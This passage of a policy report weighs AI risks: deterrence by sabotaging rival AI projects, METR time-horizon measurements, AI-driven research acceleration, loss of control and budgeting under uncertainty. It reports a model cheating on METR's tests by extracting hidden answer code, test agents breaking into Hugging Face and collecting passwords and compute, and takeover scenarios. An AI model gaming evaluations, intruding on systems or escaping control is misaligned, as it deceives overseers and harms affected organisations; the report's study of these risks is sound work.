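Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counts sabotage as effective if it delays the rival by at least six months. He and Wildeford estimate that China is about six months behind the United States in AI. Delaying American work by six months might therefore let China catch up, provided its own work continued. China would gain less if the United States sabotaged Chinese work in return.

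In the same month as the proposal, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an essay doubting that either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr repeats their main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he writes that neither side could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI depends on a few huge sites and on fragile supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

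Part of this disagreement is about the aim of sabotage. Stopping one training project might require damaging only a few sites, while crippling a country's AI industry would require damaging many. Stopping one project is more feasible, but it leaves the developer more able to move the work elsewhere.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway. Suppose it values success at 100 and thinks sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the project. Giving up is worth 0, and carrying on is worth 20 on average. Giving up is better only if successful sabotage would do more than 25 units of other harm, because 0.8 × 25 = 20.

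Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might continue development despite the threat. They think the threat would still help, because these states would have to divert money from research to protection. Their refusal to negotiate would also reveal their intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would persist if it expected steadily harsher responses.

That is a reasonable answer to the calculation, since harsher responses add the harm needed to make giving up worthwhile. But giving it means accepting much of RAND's case. If losing the project is not enough to deter a rival, the deterrence has to come from the danger of a wider conflict, which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr want to avoid.

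### Where does the line lie?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. They say disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation without people. Delaney answers that automation of research is a matter of degree. A developer could raise AI's share of the research from 60% to 70%, and then to 80%, without taking any single step that seemed to justify a war.

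A clear line might also come too late. The critic David Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If spies needed two months to confirm a recursion and leaders needed another month to act, they would have time to respond to a year-long recursion but not a six-week one. Governments could draw the line earlier, but it would then cover more ordinary research.

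Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the US power grid to test where that threshold lies. Delaney gives the example of NATO airspace. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

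These examples involve unusual acts that both sides would recognise as hostile. AI research is routine work for companies, so its developers may not realise when a rival has started to see it as a threat. The American warning about cyberattacks is also a problem for MAIM, because if it discourages attacks on the power grid, it should discourage attacks on data centres too. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point about the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a serious enough cyberattack.

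### Delaney's odds

Delaney estimates the probability of each part of the argument, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China considers sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

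The same figures imply the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney puts the chance of an American retreat after sabotage at 25%, and the chance of two nuclear-armed states being in open conflict over AI, with neither having given way, at 17%. The risk of open conflict deserves as much attention as the chance of a retreat.

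The numbers are one person's judgements, and Delaney notes that they affect one another. China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to escalate, and it might see no need to attack if it thought it could catch up. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller likewise suggests that China's leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to make better use of it. They would then rather steal American AI than destroy it.

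Delaney separates the question of whether states will behave this way from whether they should. Someone who thinks researchers need a long pause to make AI safe might accept some risk of war to get one, and would want data centres to stay vulnerable. Someone who fears nuclear war more, or does not want China to share control of the future, might prefer to protect the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Research on verification would be useful in both cases.

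### Why nuclear restraint was safer

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where AI differs from nuclear technology, because the differences show which nuclear policies would not suit AI. Wildeford and Delaney list several such differences.

| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
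|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable trigger | A dangerous project can grow out of ordinary research |
| The victim usually knows who attacked | Sabotage may be hard to trace |
| Enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate | It is unclear what would survive an AI-enabled attack |
| Retaliation would almost certainly be devastating | The developer might rebuild or move its work |

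Nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, known as second-strike forces, made restraint safe. A president who received an uncertain report of incoming missiles could wait for confirmation, because submarines at sea could retaliate later. Striking first offered little, since the other side could also retaliate. By contrast, a state that wants to stop a recursion may lose its only chance to act if it waits for confirmation.

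Mazarr argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence because it relies on both sides being ready to strike first. The Cold War was stable because neither side could strike first without facing retaliation. With Rehman and Mueller, he warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side would study the other's research with near-paranoid intensity.

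Hendrycks and Khoja say it is unfair to judge their proposal, MAIM, by the standards of retaliation. They describe it as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it doesn't require a state to identify its attacker, because the prospect of anonymous sabotage can also deter. They also think critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. In their view, a standoff needs to last only until states can agree on something more verifiable.

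The reply deals fairly well with the objection about tracing attacks, but not with the pressure to act early. Iran is also a poor comparison, because it has no nuclear weapons and could retaliate far less than China or the United States. The American decision about China in the 1960s is a little closer, and the United States held back in that case.

Mazarr would restore the logic of nuclear deterrence by making each country's AI industry able to survive an attack. He calls this a "Resilient Equilibrium". The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up in AI and protect their infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War.

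This approach depends on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one side control. Such gradual progress would also give states much less reason to attack. If recursive self-improvement moves quickly instead, the same protection would shield a state seeking dominance. Fearon doubts that a state could escape nuclear retaliation, which also weakens the motive to attack, since a state that expects its nuclear forces to survive has less to fear from a rival's AI. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so exaggerated claims about AI could provoke an attack even if Fearon is right.

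A state that fears a rival's advance seems more likely to respond with limited, deniable sabotage than with a missile strike, because sabotage carries less risk of retaliation. It is much more doubtful that sabotage would produce stable deterrence, because an anonymous fault in a training run may slow a developer down without revealing who objected or what the developer would have to do to prevent another.

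### Ambiguity or haste

A standoff would also prolong the period before AGI, which the political scientist Sarah Kreps considers the most dangerous. In her chapter of the collection, she argues that states miscalculate when they cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend. Each assumes the worst, builds up its own capabilities and so alarms the other. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

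Kreps therefore thinks a quick move to AGI could be safer than a slow one, provided rivals can follow each other's progress. They would need signs such as test results and the amount of computing power in use, but would not need to see the code. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

Brundage thinks haste is the greater danger. The leading AI companies say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do, and outside testing that once took months now often takes days or weeks. He expects similar shortcuts to have worse results as armed forces adopt AI. Automated systems could escalate a clash before people understood it, or a state could attack because it believed its rival was weeks from an unstoppable weapon. He wants shared safety standards, ways to verify them, and rewards and penalties that make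 states comply.

Both could be right, as a hypothetical example shows. If each year of ambiguity carried a 2% chance of a mistaken attack, the total chance over 15 years would be about 26%. Cutting the period to three years would reduce this to about 6%. But if the rush raised the yearly chance to 10%, the total over three years would be about 27%, so shortening the period would not have reduced the risk.

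Their timelines differ too. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so she sees many years of ambiguity to avoid. Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, so racing can shorten it only a little.

Kreps's example of the early Cold War cannot settle the question, because that period combined uncertainty with a rapid arms build-up. Comparing governments' estimates of rivals' AI with what later proved true would be more useful. If the estimates became more accurate as development sped up, that would support Kreps's argument. If companies disclosed less as competition increased, the fast and open race she describes would look unrealistic.

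Brundage's case would be stronger if serious incidents became more common when developers shortened their tests, even among models of similar ability. OpenAI's decision to continue testing after its June warning fits his concern, but investigators would need to show that competitive pressure influenced that decision. Records of near misses between armed forces would help most, because they could show whether officers had misread a rival's intentions or relied on an inadequately tested system.

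## Timing, warning and interaction between the three threats

Kreps and Brundage disagree about racing partly because their forecasts for when AGI will arrive differ by more than a decade. The arrival date matters more for some threats than for others. A weapons attack needs only a model that gives enough help and someone willing to use it. Severe loss of control needs AI systems that can work on their own for longer, and against opposition. A disabling surprise depends on how far one state leads another, so it could come at almost any level of AI capability.

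### How fast AI is improving

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measure of the speed of AI progress. To estimate one, METR tests a model on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, from four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published a new version of its chart of these results on 20 November. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the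 news site The Information.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubles every seven months. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, newer models suggest a doubling time of about half that. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours) under each trend.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | From a working week to a working year |
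|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 3.3 times | 40 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 23 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026, from Faisal) | 10 times | 20 months |

Counting from November 2026, the fastest of these trends reaches a working year in mid-2028 and the slowest in early 2030. AGI forecasts differ by decades, so the choice of trend explains little of the disagreement among them.

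### What the time horizon leaves out

A test can measure a model's limit only if the model fails some of the tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, a gap of almost four doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

METR has since added much longer tasks, but these do not solve the problem of cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, later one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so it is an uncertain measure of the model's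 ability. The cheating was still a useful warning about how the model behaves.

Success at software tasks may also be weak evidence of ability at other work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks rarely involve other agents, scarce resources or costly mistakes, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. The November update includes some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say these abilities are getting harder to measure.

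A model's time horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model's horizon fell from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that we can learn nothing about reliability from a 50% success rate. That objection is serious for a hospital or an army but weaker for a hacker who can try again, because five independent attempts at 50% give a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. Low reliability therefore limits useful work more than it limits attacks that are easy to repeat and hard to notice.

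### Forecasts and real work

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such charts with companies' records of their own AI use. On real work, AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's.

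Part of this gap may arise because METR bases its task times on generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that a specialist might work up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as a week's work could take an OpenAI engineer half a day.

If both measures double every four months, the real-world measure will reach today's extrapolated level in about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's real-world horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But this is four months of data from one company, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to AI as the models improved. If they gave it harder tasks, the figures would understate some of the progress.

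Naam mainly criticizes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025. In its fast version of automated coding, AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts. The scenario was too fast on task length, but the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that AI's effect on the speed of research is several months ahead of the scenario. AI can be behind the scenario on task length and ahead of it on research speed because finishing long tasks alone and helping researchers are different abilities.

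When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel thought that assumption was about 80% likely, so its answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. To count as AGI, AI would have to outperform a top-tenth professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI system could help make a weapon or disable a power grid long before it met that standard, so 2050 is a poor guide to when any of the three threats begins.

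The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion about AI's future into three views: that present claims are mostly hype, that AI will be powerful but manageable, and that systems will become increasingly autonomous or superhuman. Severe loss of control is mainly a worry under the third view. Weapons misuse and strategic surprise are also possible under the second, which is a reason to prepare for them even if superintelligence never arrives.

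### AI that speeds up AI research

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. If better AI makes research faster, and faster research makes better AI, progress will outpace past trends. The effect will fade if something else limits research.

METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It mainly concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

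| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own index of test scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall range | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Different ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Staff estimates of their own speed | Up to 12 times |

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it calls this number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Naam suggests that Anthropic started from behind and was partly catching up. The lower figure with other companies' models fits this explanation. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the change.

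METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and one person's gain need not speed up the whole company. The two figures can both be roughly right, as a simple formula shows. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *k* = 12, research goes 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did that half of the work instantly, the speed of research would only double. But if AI made 90% of the work 12 times as fast, research would go 5.7 times as fast. The future pace of research therefore depends more on how much of the remaining work AI takes over than on how much better it gets at the work it already does.

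*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will take over most research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI research effort rivals human effort, the total would grow enormously, and a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. According to the paper, progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

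OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. Its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46%, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models, which is much closer to improving AI. Staff said people still came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

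More direct tests have found small contributions from AI. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a method that volunteers had already improved many times. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. People had spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The volunteers may already have found the easy improvements, and newer models have since been released. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report a top score of 12% on a broad new test that includes AI self-improvement, biology and cybersecurity. Designers of new tests usually choose problems that current models fail, so a low first score is weak evidence of how long scores will stay low.

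METR's study is the strongest evidence that the feedback has begun, because METR saw data that other outsiders could not. It found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July break-in, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Repeating the study at several companies would be more informative than another benchmark. If staff reported growing personal gains while the companies' pace stayed near double, that would suggest the limits on research are real.

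### When each threat could arrive

Weapons of mass destruction could be the nearest threat, because an attack would not require AGI or automated research. Developers can no longer rule out that their models would seriously help novices build such weapons, though the physical obstacles remain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that several attackers used AI for planning in 2025, but that there is little evidence it improved the results. Faster AI research would bring this threat closer mainly by making the previous year's best abilities cheap and easy to download.

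**Loss of control** has begun in its mildest form, as the July break-in showed. A bounded loss would need agents that survive for weeks while skilled people try to remove them. Agents have some of the hacking ability this requires, but their ability to survive that long is unproven. Christiano sees meaningful risk of a takeover even in the next 6 to 12 months, and expects automated research to bring much faster gains within a year or two (Christiano and Wiblin). Naam's figures imply a much longer timeline. A permanent loss would also require AI systems to maintain their own power supply and hardware, or to keep people doing it for them.

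**Strategic surprise** has no capability threshold of its own. Suppose one country's developers are six months ahead and double their pace while a rival's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old rate and the rival has made one, so the lead has grown from 6 months to 18. We can't infer from METR's result at one American company whether the United States is pulling away from China in this way. To disable a rival, the leader must also turn its lead into something usable, which could be quick for a cyber weapon and slow for a new submarine sensor.

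### The threats compared

| | Loss of control | AI-enabled WMD | Strategic surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | An AI system, or many together | A person, group or state | A rival state |
| Intent | No person need intend harm | Someone wants to kill | The rival wants an advantage, or only fears falling behind |
| Required capability | Long independent action against opposition | Enough help to fill the attacker's gaps | A useful lead over the victim |
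| Warning time | Days to years | Months or more for the model's ability, perhaps none for a given attack | Very short for cyber, years for weapons that need factories |
| Visibility | Good for public models, poor inside companies | Poor for small groups | Good for data centres and new forces, poor for software |
| Reversibility | From easy to impossible, by degree | Deaths are permanent, and a spreading disease is hard to recall | Possible if the state and its forces survive |
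| Does deterrence apply? | To developers, but doubtfully to the system | To states, but weakly to lone attackers | Yes, though it may fail in a crisis |

The table treats the AI system as the actor in a loss of control, but a regulator might instead name the company that gave it access. The Federation of American Scientists points out that weak oversight of a powerful system, ordinarily a vulnerability, can turn the system into a threat. The choice of actor affects policy because governments can fine or prosecute a company before anything goes wrong, but can only try to contain a system that has escaped.

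It is also unclear whether anyone could deter such a system. A threat of shutdown works only on a system that acts to avoid shutdown, and many of the July agents gave up their own runs to help others. Threatening to withhold a reward might influence a system that pursues a high score, but only until it learned to produce the score itself. Planners should probably rely on limited access and prompt shutdown rather than deterrence.

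Warning time is the most disputed row. Someone who expects gradual change can point to the weeks of warning before the July break-in. But governments get no warning from signs that only a company can see, and the newest signs come from models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the systems behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. Zvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump.

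Warnings from inside companies are hard to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both points are fair, and a government could resolve the conflict between them by reading the full evidence in confidence.

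Even when a threshold is agreed, experts may disagree about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed that threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in November, writing that the company seemed to have passed the line it calls "dramatic acceleration". If specialists with the data cannot agree on whether a threshold has been crossed, officials may wait for a clearer warning.

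Faster technology shortens warning time without making governments any faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis running at ten times the speed, which would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help leaders think faster, but allies, parliaments and armies would still need time to act.

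### How one threat could lead to another

**Racing shortens safety testing.** Fear of a rival's advance can lead developers to release or use systems they do not fully understand, which makes loss of control more likely. This is the best supported of the links, because companies say in their policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. However, nobody has shown that competition caused a particular accident. Public calls for restraint have had limited effect. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, urged the industry in November to leave its "default path", but the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down (Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes both).

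*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, an August 2026 paper, studies civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts not fought between great powers. It argues that a government losing such a war might deploy an AI system before testing it properly, or use one to replace officials it has lost. Inspectors might be unable to see what the system was doing, tell whether it or a person had caused some damage, or reach it to shut it down. War could also make commanders more cautious, since an unreliable weapon may be worse than none. The paper calls this argument its most speculative and gives no estimate. The argument also applies only once such governments have highly capable AI.

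**Stolen models could spread weapons capability.** A state that steals a model to catch up with a rival may then lose it to criminals or pass it to an armed group it supports. Each step is plausible, and unlike uranium, a model can be copied easily. However, there appears to be no public case of a stolen frontier model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction.

Drones offer an imperfect precedent. The August paper reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and that people linked to cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to get drone training. Most of the rise came before those reports, so the training cannot explain it. The case also involves the spread of human skill rather than knowledge held by an AI. It suggests that groups can learn in war zones how to use a weapon under real conditions, which they could not learn from a stolen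 model alone. According to the paper, more such conflicts would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism.

**A system outside human control might seek weapons.** Christiano lists new weapons among the advantages an AI system could have over people. Such a system might design a pathogen and pay or deceive someone into making it. This link has the least evidence. The July agents collected passwords and computing power, but the investigators reported no sign that the agents were seeking weapons. The system would also face the same shortage of materials and equipment as a human attacker. Checks on synthetic DNA orders would therefore help against both, provided suppliers verified who was ordering rather than trusting a convincing email.

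**An incident could look like an attack.** Hugging Face called in law enforcement before it knew that the intruders were OpenAI's test agents. If similar agents had broken into a Chinese electricity company during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American company's explanation. The August paper adds that autonomous weapons in a proxy war might misidentify a target and strike a great power's forces.

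The historical evidence that false alarms happen is good, but the evidence that they lead to war is weaker. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and none started a war. That record could reflect either a safe system or luck. If each alarm had carried a one in 10,000 chance of starting a war (an invented figure), the total risk over those years would have been about 11%.

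The August paper uses a formula to explain why this record may not last. In slightly simplified form, the expected number of great-power wars that grow out of smaller conflicts is

*N* × *I* × *E* × (1 − *D*)

*N* is the number of smaller conflicts, *I* the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, *E* the chance that this creates pressure towards direct war, and *D* the chance that leaders then de-escalate. None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy conflicts led to direct war between the superpowers, which suggests that *D* was very high. But even a small fall in *D*, from 99% to 98%, would double the expected number of direct wars if *N*, *I* and *E* stayed the same.

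AI could lower *D* by leaving leaders less time or by filling a crisis with convincing fakes. It could also raise *D* by improving early warning. The paper finds the direction of the overall effect clearer than its size, and it warns against adding up such pathways as if they were independent. For example, the spread of AI to more actors makes both terrorism and proxy wars more dangerous, so an analyst who scored each separately could count the same cause twice.

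## Setting priorities when timelines are uncertain

A government that takes all three threats seriously still has to decide what to fund first. The best choice may depend on how fast AI improves, and forecasts differ by decades. Planners can rank options by expected loss, minimise the largest regret, look for plans that do tolerably well in many futures, or act when a preset trigger occurs.

An invented example shows how these methods differ. A government can concentrate its budget on controlling AI systems or on biodefence, or split it between the two. AI progress will be either fast or slow. The table gives the total harm to the country in each case, in arbitrary units.

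| Plan | Loss if progress is fast | Loss if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Control of AI systems | 40 | 50 |
| Biodefence | 90 | 20 |
| Split | 55 | 30 |

Fast AI progress strengthens the case for prioritising work on AI control, because highly capable agents may arrive before anyone has learned to contain them. If progress is slow, the main danger is a human attacker with some help from AI, so biodefence does more good.

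### Ranking by expected loss

Expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of fast progress is *p*, the expected losses are:

- Control: 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 10*p*
- Biodefence: 90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 70*p*
- Split: 55*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 + 25*p*

Biodefence has the lowest expected loss if the probability of fast progress is below about 22%. The split has the lowest between 22% and 57%, and control has the lowest above 57%. At 40%, the expected loss is 40 for the split, 46 for control and 48 for biodefence.

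Disagreement about the chance of fast progress matters when the estimates fall on different sides of a threshold where the best budget changes. Two officials who put that chance at 30% and 50% should still choose the same budget. If their estimates were 15% and 65%, they would want opposite budgets, and better forecasts might be worth paying for.

A common mistake is to give the largest threat the most money without asking how much harm the money would prevent. Suppose loss of control has an expected loss of 100 and a programme would reduce that loss by 1%, while biological attack has an expected loss of 20 and an equally expensive programme would reduce it by 25%. The second programme would prevent a loss of 5, compared with 1 for the first, even though it addresses the smaller threat.

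The method is weakest when people cannot agree on the probabilities. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, say that people then usually either reach gridlock because they argue about forecasts instead of solutions, or become overconfident in a plan that suits only one future.

The debate over terrorism insurance shows how one unexamined assumption can determine an expected loss. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government guaranteed insurers against losses from very large attacks, and in 2007 Congress debated whether to renew the guarantee. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that the guarantee saved money under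 almost any other assumption about those payments. Congress renewed the guarantee. This account comes from RAND, which was reporting the success of its own method.

### Minimising the largest regret

A plan's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best plan for the future that occurs. Under fast progress, the lowest possible loss in the example is 40, so the split has a regret of 55 − 40 = 15. A planner can choose the plan whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

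| Plan | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of AI systems | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Biodefence | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Split | 15 | 10 | 15 |

Minimising the largest regret favours the split and requires no estimate of *p*. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain that this appeals to public bodies because they need a clear procedure that nobody can accuse of favouritism. Regret also excludes harm that no plan could prevent. A rule based only on the largest loss might choose a plan because it was very slightly better in a disaster where every plan did terribly, even if it was much worse everywhere else.

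But the choice can depend on options that nobody would pick. Suppose someone adds a moratorium on AI development to the list, with a loss of 10 under fast progress and 100 under slow progress, because in the slow case the country would give up AI's benefits for little gain in safety. The best possible loss under fast progress is now 10. The largest regret rises to 45 for the split and 80 for biodefence, stays at 30 for control, and is 80 for the moratorium. The method now selects control, although the losses for control and the split have not changed. An agency that wanted the money for control could get it by proposing a moratorium it knew would be rejected.

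Anderson and Zachary also show that very few scenarios determine the answer. When planners divide a budget between two programmes, at most two scenarios determine the split, however many the planners write. People who could not agree on probabilities may therefore end up arguing about which extreme scenarios to include.

Partial agreement about probabilities can help. Suppose everyone accepts only that fast progress is no more likely than slow progress, so *p* is at most 50%. The highest expected loss is then 42.5 for the split, 50 for control and 55 for biodefence, so the split is the best choice by this test too. Without that agreement, *p* could take any value, and control would be the best choice because its highest expected loss is 50, against 55 for the split.

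### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

In RAND's robust decision making, analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails. As Lempert and colleagues describe it, the people involved first agree on goals, options and uncertainties. The analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions. They look for the conditions the failures share and compare the costs of ways to avoid failure. The group can then revise the plan and repeat the process.

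The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California, had a 25-year plan that did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases and found that costs ran at least 20% over the estimate in about 120 of them. The plan was mainly vulnerable to a combination of less rain, less water soaking into the ground, and a larger climate effect on imported water than the agency had expected.

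The agency could reduce this risk without predicting the climate. When RAND added a check every five years and corrective action if the gap between supply and demand exceeded a set size, the number of expensive cases fell to about 30. The agency adopted this version with some extra recycling and water storage, which cut the number to 25. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the same method to the mix of munitions that armed forces need.

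In the example, which plans are acceptable depends on how large a loss the government can tolerate. If it can tolerate a loss of 60, both control and the split are acceptable in either future. If it can tolerate only 50, only control is acceptable, and at 45 no plan is. Officials must state a limit to use the method, but the method doesn't determine what that limit should be.

Counting cases can also bring probabilities back unnoticed, because treating 120 failures in 200 cases as a 60% chance of failure assumes that the cases are equally likely. A more serious problem is that, while engineers know roughly how rain refills an aquifer, nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system with certain permissions might take over a company. The method seems more useful for questions whose answers analysts can test, such as how long hospitals could operate without their computers.

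### Acting on a trigger

A trigger lets planners delay an expensive step until they have better evidence. Panjabi gives an example from 2023, when he worked at the White House and learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the President immediately. If these were the first cases of a pandemic, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

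Panjabi's team had already agreed on sustained spread between people as the trigger. Health officials compared records from nearby emergency rooms with those from earlier years and found no unusual rise, so Panjabi advised waiting. The trigger prevented a false alarm and would have made a real outbreak harder to dismiss.

He proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action.

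| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent experts test models for dangerous abilities before release |
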